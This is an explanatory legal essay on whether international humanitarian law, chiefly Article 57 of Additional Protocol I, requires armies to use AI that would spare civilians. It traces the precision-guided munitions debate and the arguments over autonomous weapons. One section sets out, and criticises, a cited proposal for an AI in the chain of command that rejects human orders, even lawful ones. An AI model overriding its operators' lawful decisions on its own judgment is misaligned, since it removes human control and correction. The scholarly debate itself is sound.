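# Does the Law of War Require Armies to Use AI That Would Spare Civilians?

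## The 1977 rule on precautions and the argument that it can require AI

International humanitarian law (IHL), or the law of armed conflict, governs how belligerents fight. One of its main treaties is Additional Protocol I, which states adopted in 1977 to supplement the 1949 Geneva Conventions for wars between states. Article 57 of the Protocol requires attackers to take precautions in attack, meaning steps to avoid or reduce harm to civilians. The drafters wrote it long before armies had software that could recognise a person in a video. Now that armies have such software, some lawyers ask whether Article 57 can require them to use it.

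Suppose a commander is about to bomb a building that an enemy unit uses as its headquarters. A drone has filmed the building all morning, and the commander's staff have a program that detects people and vehicles in drone video. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* (Vestner 2024) describes the American program of this kind, Project Maven, and several similar systems. Tests have shown that the staff's program picks out civilians whom analysts overlook, but nobody runs it. The bomb kills the officers inside and a family whom the drone had filmed entering by a side door. The commander did not know about the family and did not want to harm them. Did leaving the program off break the law?

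No treaty on military AI settles this question, so for now the answer has to come from the 1977 text. Few states dispute that existing law covers the technology, as The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies' *Applying International Law to AI in the Military Domain* (2025) noted, but how it applies is less settled. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) still listed precautions in attack as a possible topic for future talks.

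### Article 57, part by part

Paragraph 1 requires "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations. Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, treats this as a separate binding duty. It is broader than the rule's other duties because it covers troop movements and manoeuvres as well as attacks. Asaf Lubin, a law professor writing in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume* series, would extend it to intelligence gathering and data management, even in peacetime. But the duty is general and does not specify any particular tool, so the argument that the rule can require AI rests mostly on the narrower duties in paragraph 2(a), which apply to "those who plan or decide upon an attack".

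Under Article 57(2)(a)(i), these people must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, meaning something IHL allows an army to attack, and that no other rule of the Protocol prohibits the attack. Quéguiner does not read this as requiring certainty. In case of doubt, though, the attacker must seek more information about the target and its surroundings before striking.

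Article 57(2)(a)(ii) requires attackers to take all feasible precautions in choosing means and methods, or weapons and tactics, to avoid or at least minimise incidental harm. Incidental harm is civilian death, injury or damage from an attack aimed at a military objective. Quéguiner's examples are mostly low-tech. In the Second World War, Allied bombers struck factories in occupied countries at hours when the workers were away. In the 1991 Gulf war, pilots were advised to attack urban bridges lengthwise, so that a bomb released too early or too late would fall in the river and not on houses.

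Article 57(2)(a)(iii) then adds a proportionality test, which forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". An attack that passes this test can still be unlawful. If the headquarters is important enough, the death of a family may not be excessive, but the commander may still have breached the duty on means and methods by ignoring a feasible way to avoid that death. The argument about AI matters most for such attacks, which proportionality alone would allow.

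The article also requires attackers to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful, and to warn civilians unless circumstances do not permit it. Under paragraph 3, an attacker choosing between objectives that offer a similar military advantage must pick the one that endangers civilians least. For example, an army that wants to cut a telephone network should hit the lines outside town rather than the exchange in the centre, if either would work. Vestner suggests that AI could help with such comparisons. He argues that it could also serve the duty of constant care by giving commanders a better picture of their surroundings.

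### Whom the rule binds

The Protocol binds the 174 states that have joined it. The United States signed in 1977 but never ratified, and Israel did not sign, so the treaty does not bind two of the countries that figure most in the debate about military AI. They are still subject to customary law, which arises from general practice accepted as law and binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. Most of Article 57 is probably customary law. In its *Kupreškić* judgment of 2000, the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia found that no state, including those outside the Protocol, appeared to contest the duty of constant care in paragraph 1. Lubin treats the duty's customary status as settled, but Michael Schmitt, an American scholar whom Lubin quotes, calls it an open question.

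The more specific duties are better established. Griffiths (2021), in *Feasible precautions during urban attacks*, counts several of them as customary, and Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, thinks the verification duty is probably customary in civil wars as well as in wars between states. The two governments' own statements also support this, because neither government denies the duty to take precautions. According to SIPRI's *Compliance with IHL in the Development and Use of AWS* (2023), the United States has described in the international talks on autonomous weapons how its commands carry out that duty. Israel has answered press reports about its targeting software by insisting that its forces verify targets just as they would without AI.

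### What "feasible" means

The delegates of 1977 could not agree on a definition of "feasible", so they left it undefined. Britain, on signing, declared that the word covered what was practicable in all the circumstances, including those relevant to the success of military operations. To critics, this seemed to allow armies to put military interests first, and when Britain ratified, it added humanitarian considerations to its definition. Belgium, Canada, Italy and Spain took similar positions. The United States had stressed the balance between humanitarian and military considerations when it explained its position in 1977. So "feasible" has come to mean "practicable or practically possible" in all the circumstances of the time, humanitarian and military. As Griffiths notes, two protocols to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons contain this definition.

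The definition is unusual in letting armies weigh military burdens. Wolf points out that an army may not cite such burdens to excuse deliberately bombing civilian property, but may cite them as a reason for skipping a precaution. They include delay, a slower pace of operations, extra resources, added risk to the attacker's own troops and a lower chance of hitting the target. On his account, a precaution is feasible when its humanitarian benefit outweighs these burdens. For example, a measure might halve the share of civilians among the people an army classifies as targets. If two in ten are civilians, the measure spares one person in ten. If one in a hundred is a civilian, it spares one in two hundred, and a delay that was worth accepting in the first case may not be in the second.

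What counts as feasible is disputed. Dill (2019), in *Do attackers have a legal duty of care?*, lists several open questions, including how much danger soldiers must accept to check a target, and whether a step is still feasible if it makes success only somewhat less likely. For the sake of argument, she tries a threshold at which a step becomes infeasible if it cuts the chance of success by 25% or more. Vestner, imagining how armed forces might turn the concept into code, suggests that they could disregard a measure with less than a 20% chance of preventing civilian harm if the military reasons against it were strong. Neither number has any basis in the treaty. The drone case is one of the easier ones, because the footage already exists and running a program over it may take only a few minutes and put nobody at risk. It would be much harder if the enemy officers were already walking to their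 cars, since even a short delay could let them escape.

Lawyers judge the attacker's choice as it looked just before the attack. Griffiths asks what one might expect of a reasonable military commander in the same circumstances. SIPRI reports a common view that commanders must decide in good faith on the information reasonably available to them. Some errors in war would happen despite any amount of care, and a rule that condemned all of them would in effect forbid attacking. Quéguiner therefore holds a state responsible for negligence but not for a mistake that happens despite all feasible precautions.

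Whether the commander breached the rule therefore depends on how much a reasonable commander would have expected the program to add, given test results and earlier experience. The family's death does not prove a breach, and an empty side room would not have excused the commander. Even a brilliant program probably creates no duty if nobody has tested it, because nobody had good grounds to expect that it would help.

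### The argument in steps

With these pieces in place, the argument for compulsory AI is short:

1. Attackers must take all feasible precautions.
2. A tool that lowers the civilian harm to expect from this attack is a precaution.
3. The attacker has the tool at hand, and using it here is practicable.
4. So an attacker who leaves it unused breaches Article 57.

Article 57 requires "all" feasible precautions. Dill contrasts this with a duty of care, under which an attacker would have to do what a reasonable observer considers sufficient, and could still omit a further feasible step. Under Article 57, showing that two analysts watched the feed is therefore not a complete defence. Dill doubts that the difference matters much in practice, except where an attacker has unwittingly targeted a civilian and the extra step would have revealed it, a situation close to the drone case.

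The idea that software can be a precaution is less controversial than it may sound. American forces already use programs that simulate the effects of weapons and estimate how many non-combatants are near a target, and one of them infers who lives in an area from the types of vehicle there. Vestner counts such tools as a means of precaution. The US government promotes AI on similar grounds. *United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) quotes Mallory Stewart, then an assistant secretary of state, on AI that helps commanders "avoid unintended engagements and minimize civilian casualties". The argument that the 1977 rule can require AI applies to a particular attack only if the program in question would in fact do this.

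One argument that the rule can require AI relies on the duty to verify targets. On Quéguiner's reading, attackers must systematically use the most effective means reasonably available to obtain reliable information. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the tribunal's prosecutor wrote, in a passage that Wolf quotes, that commanders must direct their forces to "use available technical means to properly identify targets". Wolf adds that the duty also applies to the choice between human analysts and an AI-assisted process. In his example the humans make fewer errors, so the precaution is to leave the AI out. But he sees no intrinsic reason why AI must err more often, and where it errs less, the same reasoning supports using it.

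The clause seems wide enough to cover the program in the drone case, even though the program looks for civilians and does not check whether the headquarters is really a headquarters. The attacker must also verify that the Protocol does not prohibit the attack, and the Protocol prohibits attacks with excessive incidental harm.

The other argument, which relies on the clause on means and methods, is less straightforward because a program that reads video is neither a weapon nor a tactic. It matters because the commander may use the result to decide to wait until the family has left, use a smaller bomb, or attack from another side. A duty to choose well among such options arguably implies a duty to find out what they would do to civilians, but that duty is inferred, whereas the duty to verify is in the text. An earlier dispute over the same clause concerned precision-guided bombs, which were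 plainly means of attack.

### Using a tool and acquiring one

The duty discussed so far is to use, in a given attack, a tool the attacker already has. Even that duty is not settled law. Dill says it is contested whether attackers must use the capabilities available to them to verify a target. Quéguiner is more confident about precise weapons, writing that the law requires a state to use them once they are in its arsenal and their use is practically possible.

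A duty to acquire would go further and oblige a state to buy or develop a tool it does not have. Quéguiner finds no such obligation for precise weapons, even for states that could afford them. The wording of Article 57(2)(a) also suggests there is no such duty, since it addresses the people who plan an attack, and they do not usually set the procurement budget. India's delegation at the drafting conference held that attackers need not take precautions beyond their capabilities, and Griffiths concludes that armies without drones are not bound by the standard of well-equipped armies that have them.

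The argument that the rule can require AI has a little textual support. The committee on the NATO bombing also held that a commander must set up an effective system for gathering intelligence, which seems to be a duty to build something. If the duty of constant care applies in peacetime, as Lubin argues, it might cover decisions about equipment. These points might support a duty to have some minimum surveillance capability, though Dill says even that is controversial, but they hardly support a duty to buy the best software on the market.

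In practice, the distinction between using AI and acquiring it can be unclear, as when an army owns the program but keeps it at another headquarters. The United States has argued, in a submission that SIPRI cites, that the decision on feasibility may belong to a commander with the authority to direct the necessary resources. On that view, a battalion commander without access to the program has done nothing wrong, but the general who could have provided it may have to justify not doing so.

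### Two kinds of system, and the objections

The program in the drone case is an AI decision-support system, which is software that uses AI to analyse data or make recommendations for a human who decides. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The argument is much easier to make for decision support, because a commander who runs the program keeps all the information already available and can disregard the output. However, people tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, a habit known as automation bias.

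With an autonomous weapon, the user may not know exactly where, when or in what circumstances it will apply force, and states disagree about whether Article 57 permits that. Some argue that the duty to cancel or suspend an unlawful attack requires real-time human judgement. Germany has argued that precautions do not necessarily need human intervention, for instance where users have sufficient assurance that the weapon will act foreseeably and within the law. Anyone arguing that Article 57 can require such a weapon must first show that it permits its use.

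Even for decision support, the argument faces three objections. First, the tools may be too unreliable in war to reduce civilian harm, and Viveros Álvarez (2024) warns in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* that they may increase it. Second, a program that does well in tests may be impracticable in a given attack because there is too little time, data or trained staff. Third, if the law requires commanders to use software because it errs less than people do, the same reasoning may one day require them to remove people from the decision, a problem raised in Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher's work on autonomous weapons.

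## The earlier dispute over precision-guided bombs

Lawyers argued about whether armies must use more precise weapons long before armies had AI. During the 1991 Gulf War, television networks showed cockpit videos of bombs going down chimneys and through windows. Viewers could reasonably wonder why an air force that could hit a window would ever drop an unguided bomb on a city, but guided weapons made up only 8.8% of the bombs and missiles in that war (Lucas 2003, *Precision Guided Munitions and Collateral Damage*). In a 1992 law review article, Danielle Infeld asked whether a country that owned guided bombs had to use them, and criticized the idea. NATO's air campaign over Kosovo in 1999 reopened the question, since about two-thirds of the munitions its aircraft dropped were still unguided.

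### Accuracy and precision

Engineers express a bomb's accuracy as its circular error probable, the radius of the circle within which half the bombs fall. For a B-17 bomber in the Second World War, the radius was about 3,300 feet, or a kilometre, and an air force needed about 9,000 bombs to be fairly sure of destroying a small target. The Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM), an American kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a satellite-guided one, cut the radius to about 20 feet, or 6 metres. Schmitt (2005), in *Precision attack and international humanitarian law*, gives these figures and explains that accuracy matters to civilians because an accurate bomb can carry a smaller charge and the attacker less often has to strike again.

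Schmitt uses "precision" more broadly, to include finding and identifying the target, striking it in time and checking the result. In Afghanistan, American aircraft twice bombed Red Cross warehouses that the attackers had misidentified. The weapons landed exactly where the crews had aimed them. In Iraq in 2003, accurate bombs repeatedly failed to kill Iraqi leaders because intelligence about their whereabouts went out of date so quickly. The bomb in the drone case may also have been accurate. Better guidance would probably not have saved the family, because they were inside the building the crew meant to hit.

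Accuracy can also lead to more attacks. Schmitt points out that guided bombs let attackers strike targets, especially in cities, that they previously had to leave alone because the incidental harm would have been excessive. A weapon that reduces the harm from each attack may therefore increase the total harm over a war. This weakens the humanitarian case for a duty to use the weapon, but it does not rule out the duty, because Article 57 deals mainly with individual attacks.

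### The case for a duty

The legal argument for guided bombs was simpler than the one for AI. A commander who has two bombs that would destroy the same target needs a reason to use the one that endangers more civilians. Waldemar Solf, an American delegate at the conference that drafted the Protocol, later read the clause on means and methods as an instruction to "promote the maximum feasible accuracy" when bombing military objectives in populated places. Lucas, who quotes him, cautions that Solf was giving a personal view.

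Others wanted a firmer rule. Stuart Belt, writing in the *Naval Law Review* in 2000, saw a customary duty to use guided weapons in urban areas emerging from the Kosovo campaign. Human Rights Watch, in a briefing paper published a month before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, wrote that only guided munitions should be used in populated areas. A guest contributor to the legal forum Just Security extends the question to any "more accurate weapon", including drones. On this argument, soldiers must make a deliberate effort to spare civilians as well as not intend to kill them, and an army with more accurate weapons can do more to protect them.

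### Stocks, weather and cost

A commander who uses the best guided bombs in the first week may have none left when the fighting reaches a city, so Schmitt thinks it can be more humane to hold some back. He compares laser-guided bombs with JDAMs, which are somewhat less accurate but more plentiful. A sensible commander keeps the laser-guided bombs for attacks where they would make a significant difference to civilians. Lucas similarly holds that the availability of guided bombs depends on whether the air force is planning an isolated raid or a long operation. The Just Security contributor asks whether a strict duty would make an army use up its accurate weapons before using any others.

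Weather was a serious obstacle in 1999. A laser-guided bomb homes in on a target lit by a laser, and cloud can block the beam. Cloud hung over the region for about two-thirds of the 78-day campaign, and by Lucas's account British forces could use their guided bombs on only 24% of missions. Smoke, terrain and enemy air defences can also cause problems. But satellite guidance works through cloud, and in the first two months of the American strikes on Afghanistan in 2001, satellite-guided JDAMs accounted for 4,600 of the 7,200 guided weapons that aircraft and ships delivered. The weather objection had been sound for British pilots in 1999, but within about two years it was much weaker for American pilots.

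Lucas also thinks that unguided bombs suit some targets better. He imagines soldiers gathering in a city park surrounded by houses. In his view, an attacker may saturate the park with unguided bombs, even though a few may hit the houses, if the attacker allows for wind, altitude and the bombs' inaccuracy, and the expected harm is proportionate. This seems too generous to the attacker. Article 57 would also require the commander to consider whether several guided bombs or an attack at a different hour would do.

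Opponents of a general duty disagreed about cost. A US Air Force manual that Lucas quotes denied that the law requires "the exclusive use of expensive precision-guided weapons". Schmitt finds no basis in IHL for considering expense once a weapon has reached the forces in the field. In Schmitt's view, they must use it if it is available, makes good military sense and would reduce harm to civilians. Price still matters indirectly, because an air force buys fewer of an expensive weapon and then has a small stock to conserve. A JDAM cost roughly $20,000, while *Know Your Enemy* (Marchant, 2019) cites a reported price of about $1.35 million for a Tomahawk cruise missile.

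### Rich and poor armies

A duty to use guided bombs would fall mainly on the armies that have them. According to Marchant, the United States flew the vast majority of precision missions in the Kosovo campaign, and some allies had not invested in precision guidance. Under a strict duty, a raid with unguided bombs might have been unlawful for an American crew but lawful for a crew from one of those allies. The Just Security contributor finds this hard to reconcile with law that has always applied equally to all belligerents. States might also spend their money on other weapons to escape the duty.

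Schmitt accepts that armies with better equipment must take more care, because what is feasible depends on the technology an attacker has. This seems the better view, because the same rule applies to everyone and only the steps needed to comply differ. Lucas draws a similar lesson from India's statement at the drafting conference. The statement excuses a poor army from buying guided bombs, but it also suggests that an army that owns them must use them where they would reduce harm and still achieve the military objective. The worry about incentives is harder to answer, and software raises it in a different form.

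### The review of the NATO bombing

The sentence about "available technical means" comes from the *Final Report to the Prosecutor* (2000), by the committee that reviewed the bombing for the Yugoslavia tribunal (ICTY). The committee qualified it in the next sentence, writing that commanders and aircrews must have "some range of discretion" over which available resources to use and how to use them. It added that if precautions have worked in a very high percentage of cases, a small number of failures does not necessarily make them inadequate in general.

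Together, the two sentences seem to forbid a commander from ignoring technical means altogether but let the commander choose among them. The commander in the drone case could answer that the staff used technical means, since a drone filmed the building all morning, and that the commander had discretion to rely on analysts to watch the film. But the commander presumably needs some reason for that choice, and "nobody thought to switch the program on" is a weak one.

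The committee's report is also a limited guide to Article 57. The committee's task was to advise on whether to open criminal investigations, and the offence of unlawful attack required intention or recklessness, not simple negligence. But a state can breach its duty to take precautions without any of its officers committing a crime. The committee also worked entirely from documents, most of them public.

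### Where the dispute settled

Supporters of a general duty did not prevail. Customary law requires a general and consistent practice that states follow out of a sense of legal obligation, and Lucas doubted that either element would develop. Many air forces still relied on unguided bombs. The United States used guided ones far more consistently, but mainly because they were effective. In 1999 they made up 35% of the ground-attack weapons and destroyed 74% of the targets. Lucas also expected weapons to change faster than custom could form. A decade later, the German military's 2013 manual stated that the law contained no obligation to use guided munitions.

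Lucas himself accepted a narrower duty, under which the law may require a guided bomb in a particular attack, judged on the information available at the time. The German manual states that an army sometimes needs guided weapons to meet its obligation to minimise incidental harm. So does a 2009 manual on air and missile warfare by experts under a Harvard programme. The British manual, which Marchant also quotes, states that unguided bombs remain lawful but that new technology changes the standard for choosing munitions.

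*Precision Air Warfare and the Law of Armed Conflict* (Markham and Schmitt, 2013) states the position most directly. An attacker must use a guided weapon if doing so is feasible and would reduce harm to civilians, but has no duty to acquire one and may save scarce weapons for later fighting in a city. Markham and Schmitt reject any duty to use guided weapons whenever they are available, because the decision always depends on the circumstances. The Just Security contributor, after setting out the difficulties, also favours deciding case by case. These views are not binding as a treaty is, but they are widely shared. If the law treats AI the same way, a rule that armies must always use it is unlikely, but a duty to run a particular program before a particular attack is quite plausible.

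### From bombs to software

A program that reads drone video is more like surveillance than a guidance kit, because it tells the attacker about the target and doesn't steer the bomb. This helps the argument for compulsory AI, since Markham and Schmitt write that an attack without surveillance is unlawful if a reasonable soldier would consider the surveillance feasible and helpful in identifying the target. Schmitt had earlier listed what such a soldier might weigh: the time needed to gather and process the information, how much uncertainty it would clear up, competing demands on the system, and the risk to the system and its operators. Time and risk are minor in the drone case, so the main factors are competing demands and how much uncertainty the program would clear up.

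Competing demands matter less for software because an army can copy it. A laser-guided bomb can be used only once, but a program can run repeatedly and in many headquarters at the same time, so most of the argument about saving stocks doesn't apply. Drones, computing power, communications links and people trained to check the results are still scarce. An army might also want to keep a program in reserve so that the enemy does not learn how to fool it. Marchant recounts that Iraqi forces deceived advanced American sensors in 1991 with decoys and camouflage. But this is a weaker excuse than having no guided bombs left, especially if the army already uses the program elsewhere.

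The amount of uncertainty the program would clear up is harder to measure than a bomb's error, which is a distance. Investigators have used measurements of bombs' errors to correct official claims. After the Gulf War, the Pentagon reported that bombs from its F-117 stealth aircraft had hit their targets 80% of the time. A 1997 review by the US General Accounting Office, which Marchant cites, put the figure between 41% and 60%. *Targeting and Proportionality during the NATO Bombing Campaign against Yugoslavia* cites press reports that around 65% of the Royal Air Force's laser-guided bombs were confirmed to have hit their targets in 1999, and that 28% of Canada's missed.

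Investigators can measure how far a bomb's crater is from its target. Counting the times a program overlooks a child in a back room is harder, because someone has to find out independently who was in the building, which is often impossible after a bombing. The program can miss people who are there or report people who are not, so one number doesn't describe its performance, and its error rates may change with the camera, the light and the way people dress. A commander can rely on a bomb's test results with some confidence if the weather is similar, but it is much less clear when a test of the software in one city is good evidence about how it will perform in another.

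This difficulty makes the problem of incentives worse. An army could escape a duty to use guided bombs only by not having them. With software, it might own the program but avoid testing it, since an untested program probably creates no duty. The law of precautions would then favour armies that did less to find out what their tools could do.

The analogy is weakest where software replaces human judgement. Switching from unguided to guided bombs does not in itself change who decides what to attack, but a program's report that a house is empty may determine whether it is attacked. Guided bombs still affected judgement indirectly. They are often more accurate from high altitude, because they have longer to home in on the target, but a pilot at that height sees less of the ground. In April 1999, NATO aircraft struck a refugee convoy near Djakovica in Kosovo and killed 70 to 75 civilians. Human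 Rights Watch, which Schmitt quotes, concluded that altitude seemed to have kept a pilot from identifying the target properly. An army that replaced the analysts watching the video with software could make a similar mistake. The history of guided bombs therefore supports a duty to run the program alongside the analysts much more than it supports a duty to run it in their place.

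## Autonomous weapons and the pressure to remove human decisions, from 2012

With an autonomous weapon, software rather than a person decides to fire. In November 2012 Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons because, in its view, they could not comply with IHL. That month the US Department of Defense issued a directive that mostly limited such weapons to non-lethal uses and human-supervised local defence, unless senior officials approved an exception. Schmitt (2013), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, complained that the Human Rights Watch report had failed to examine precautions in attack. He then expanded his reply into an article with Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army officer.

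### The choice of means

In *Out of the Loop*, Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) apply each part of Article 57 to autonomous weapons. To verify a target, an army must make full use of the weapon's sensors. If another tool would measurably improve identification and is feasible to use, the army must use it too. In their example, a drone first narrows down where the enemy forces are, so that the weapon is less likely to mistake civilians for fighters.

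But Schmitt and Thurnher call the choice of means "the key to the controversy". Suppose an army can attack a target with either an autonomous weapon or a human-controlled one, and expects the autonomous weapon to cause more incidental harm. If the human-controlled weapon is as likely to succeed and doesn't put its operator at significant risk, the law forbids using the autonomous weapon. They think this should reassure many of the people who want a ban.

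They argue that a ban could make things worse for civilians. An autonomous weapon might carry non-lethal arms that crewed systems lack, have better sensors, or decide better than a person in a very dangerous or rapidly changing place. If states had banned it, an attacker could lawfully use the human-controlled weapon, provided the attack was proportionate, and civilians would face the greater risk. This was speculation in 2013, when, according to their paper, no such weapon had gone beyond the design stage. By 2020 there was at least one plausible example. *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (Jensen 2020) cites the Israeli Harpy NG, which can circle for up to nine hours and attacks enemy radars.

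### The same rule in reverse

The rule on means does not favour human-controlled weapons. If an army expects a human-controlled weapon to cause more harm than an autonomous one that would do the job equally well, the rule forbids using the human-controlled weapon. An army that still wants to attack must then use the autonomous one.

Schmitt and Thurnher come close to this. They write that an attacker could lawfully use the human-controlled weapon "in the absence of the autonomous weapon system", which suggests that the attacker might not be free to use it if an autonomous one were available. But neither article's discussion of precautions states a duty to use the autonomous weapon. The joint article's conclusion says only that a ban could deny commanders "a valuable tool" for protecting civilians. Schmitt and Thurnher were arguing against a ban, so they only needed to show that the law permits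 some of these weapons. The duty follows from their premises, but they do not endorse it.

The reversed rule may also be harder for an army to avoid. Danger to the operator can excuse an army from using a human-controlled weapon, but an autonomous weapon has no crew to endanger. It still has military drawbacks. Schmitt accepts that an enemy might take control of one by cyberattack and turn it on friendly forces or civilians. An army may also own only a few.

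### Harm that nobody can estimate

Herbach (2012) also started from Article 57 in *Into the Caves of Steel* but came to nearly the opposite view. In a passage that Schmitt and Thurnher quote, he argued that precaution counts against fielding autonomous combat robots at all, because the prospects of avoiding incidental harm "could simply not be gauged in the feasibility calculation".

They reply in a footnote that they accept neither his factual claims nor his legal ones. They give no reasons there, but other parts of their article suggest some. They want lawyers who review new weapons to work with engineers on measures of reliability, and they cite the American directive, which requires tests under realistic conditions, including enemy interference. They also hold that whether an attacker has met the duty to take precautions depends on the circumstances of each attack, so a review before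 the weapon enters service cannot settle it. A weapon too unpredictable for a city might be acceptable against tanks in an empty desert.

Schmitt and Thurnher seem right that Article 57 does not rule out all autonomous weapons in advance. But a narrower version of Herbach's point holds for weapons whose harm nobody can estimate. Armies probably have no duty to use such a weapon, just as they have none to use an untested program, and choosing it over a human-controlled weapon with a good record would be hard to defend. An estimate can also go out of date during a mission. Schmitt and Thurnher concede that using an autonomous weapon generally becomes less reasonable the longer it has been since a person last programmed it, for instance because civilians have changed their daily movements.

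### Machines that refuse orders

A duty to use AI need not involve AI that fires weapons. Grimal and Pollard (2021), in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, argue that the duty to take feasible precautions will, at least in the future, require commanders to use available AI to question human decisions routinely and prevent mistakes. They write that commanders "will have to use" such systems, and also argue that commanders must ultimately respect the systems' refusals to follow orders.

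The paper proposes an "embodied artificial intelligence", a machine with a place in the chain of command. It would continuously check the target and the proportionality of the attack, and look for signs that revenge or self-preservation had influenced the order. Several separate programs would each make one determination. If they found human error, the machine would reject the order, even if it complied with IHL. The paper applies this scheme to an extreme case, an order to launch nuclear weapons.

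Here the duty is explicit, but the support for it is thin. The paper assumes that future machines will decide well enough to count, at first sight, as "conscious". It also says that human involvement always brings human error, which is true, but software makes errors too. It compares its system to the anti-stall mechanism that corrects a pilot's mistake, yet its own footnote records that a malfunctioning anti-stall system led to the grounding of every Boeing 737 Max in 2019. Human error alone doesn't show that adding a machine would lower the expected harm. Rejecting lawful orders also goes further than Article 57, which contains no test of a commander's motives.

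Still, the argument for requiring armies to use AI is stronger for a system like this one, which can only stop attacks, than for an autonomous weapon. If the system stops an attack by mistake, the army usually loses a target, but an autonomous weapon that fires by mistake may kill civilians.

### Whether Article 57 requires human judgment

Jensen argues that Article 57 does not reserve targeting decisions for people. If it did, it could not also require an army to delegate them. In his view, the article requires an analysis that either a person or a machine can complete, and future weapons may do it as well as people do, or better. He adds that states disagree too widely for anyone to claim that the law already prohibits weapons from doing so. He also quotes the legal scholar Masahiro Kurosaki, who calls the law's human-centred approach "merely a product of the history" of the field.

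The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes IHL, disagrees. In a 2019 paper that Jensen quotes, it wrote that the rules require "context-specific judgements" by those who plan, decide upon and carry out attacks, and that AI systems, including those that only give advice, must leave combatants able to make these judgements. The text partly supports this view, since the delegates of 1977 presumably meant people when they referred to those who plan or decide upon an attack.

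Schmitt and Thurnher accept that people must make the subjective judgements, but argue that they can make them in advance. A commander might set the number of civilian deaths that would be acceptable for destroying a tank, and the weapon would not fire if its estimate were higher. They suggest that one civilian death per tank would generally be reasonable in intense fighting. The commander who sets that limit and launches the weapon has, in a fairly ordinary sense, planned and decided upon an attack. This reading seems tenable, although it lets the commander decide with less information than someone watching the target would have.

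### When human confirmation adds errors

Jensen's argument shows at most that Article 57 permits delegation. The pressure to go further comes from measured performance.

Suppose an army plans 1,000 attacks, 100 of which would endanger civilians whom nobody has noticed. A program checks every attack and detects the civilians in 90 of those cases. If the program alone decides, the other 10 dangerous attacks go ahead. The army then adds an officer who can overrule the program either way. The officer spots the civilians in four of the 10 cases that the program missed, but wrongly dismisses eight of its 90 correct warnings. In this invented example, the officer raises the number of attacks that endanger civilians from 10 to 14, so a rule that demands the least harmful feasible arrangement seems to require the army to remove the officer.

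Delay can have the same effect if civilians arrive while the officer is still checking. Schmitt and Thurnher expected military pressures to push armies toward removing human decisions too. By some estimates, a single Predator drone needed at least 55 people to operate it. An enemy can also jam the link to a remote operator, and combat may become too fast for people to follow. These pressures affect whether human confirmation, which can itself be a precaution, is feasible. An army is allowed to drop it if it becomes impracticable. The law might therefore permit an army to remove the officer for military reasons and require it to do so for humanitarian reasons.

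But the army could instead let either the program or the officer stop an attack, and let neither overrule the other. Only six attacks would then go ahead, fewer than with the program alone. Nobody could dismiss a false alarm, however, so the army would lose some lawful attacks. If false alarms are rare, this arrangement is probably feasible, and Article 57 favours keeping the officer. If they are common, someone has to separate them from the real warnings, and much depends on how well that person does it. A duty to use a program's advice therefore need not become a duty to delegate the decision, though it may limit the officer's freedom to ignore a warning.

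This arrangement doesn't help when there is no time for a person to check. Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets, can already operate automatically, with a human able to intervene. A delay of a few minutes will often matter less in a planned attack on a headquarters. Article 57 never obliges an army to attack, so a commander who wants a human check but has no time for one can lawfully hold fire.

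Testing a program's judgement that civilian deaths would be excessive is even harder than counting the civilians it misses, because reasonable commanders disagree about the answer. In 2013, Schmitt and Thurnher thought machines were unlikely to make robust assessments of military advantage soon. Software has improved greatly since then, but there is still no agreed set of right answers to test it against. Measured performance might therefore justify using software to find civilians, but it is a poor basis for letting software decide how many deaths are acceptable.

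### The freedom not to shoot

Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, oppose autonomous weapons even if they follow the law better than people do. They acknowledge that some scholars would consider such weapons "legal or even legally required". They object that IHL permits soldiers to attack lawful targets but does not oblige them to. They retell George Orwell's story from the Spanish Civil War of declining to shoot an enemy soldier who was running half-dressed and holding up his trousers, although the law would have allowed the shot. They argue that an autonomous weapon would use force to the full extent the law allows, leaving no chance for someone to decide otherwise. They therefore want "meaningful human control", meaning that a person can intervene in the targeting decision during the attack.

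This is a serious moral objection, but it does not fully rebut the argument from Article 57. Orwell spared an enemy soldier, while precautions in attack protect civilians. If an autonomous weapon would kill fewer civilians, keeping a soldier free to show mercy to the enemy would mean more civilian deaths. Shany and Shereshevsky accept that their argument might no longer hold if machines dramatically outperformed people and considerably reduced harm, but they don't say how large the difference would have to be. They say the argument would also weaken if engineers built weapons that showed similar restraint.

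They also concede that IHL does not explicitly require human control. They try to base such a requirement on the general principle of humanity and, with more confidence, on human rights law, but recognise that important states might reject it. For now, their argument is a better reason to adopt a new rule than a defence for a commander accused of breaching Article 57. It has little bearing on the drone case, since they see an important moral difference between autonomous weapons and AI decision-support systems. It is also consistent with the arrangement in which an officer can stop any attack, because the officer may do so out of pity.

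### What states have said

The American directive of 2012 requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not necessarily require a person to approve every shot. In a 2018 working paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, the United States argued that such technology could reduce harm to civilians, for instance by making forces more aware of them. This argument supports the factual premise of a duty to use the technology, but falls well short of accepting that duty. In a 2019 statement to the talks, which Jensen quotes, Britain said that human control comes from safeguards across a weapon's whole development and use. It also said that nobody had produced clear evidence that existing rules were inadequate.

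In 2021 the ICRC called for new binding rules, including bans on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people. If states adopted such bans, their commanders could not have a duty to use a prohibited weapon, however well it performed. Those states would be choosing to accept the possible harm to civilians that Schmitt and Thurnher describe.

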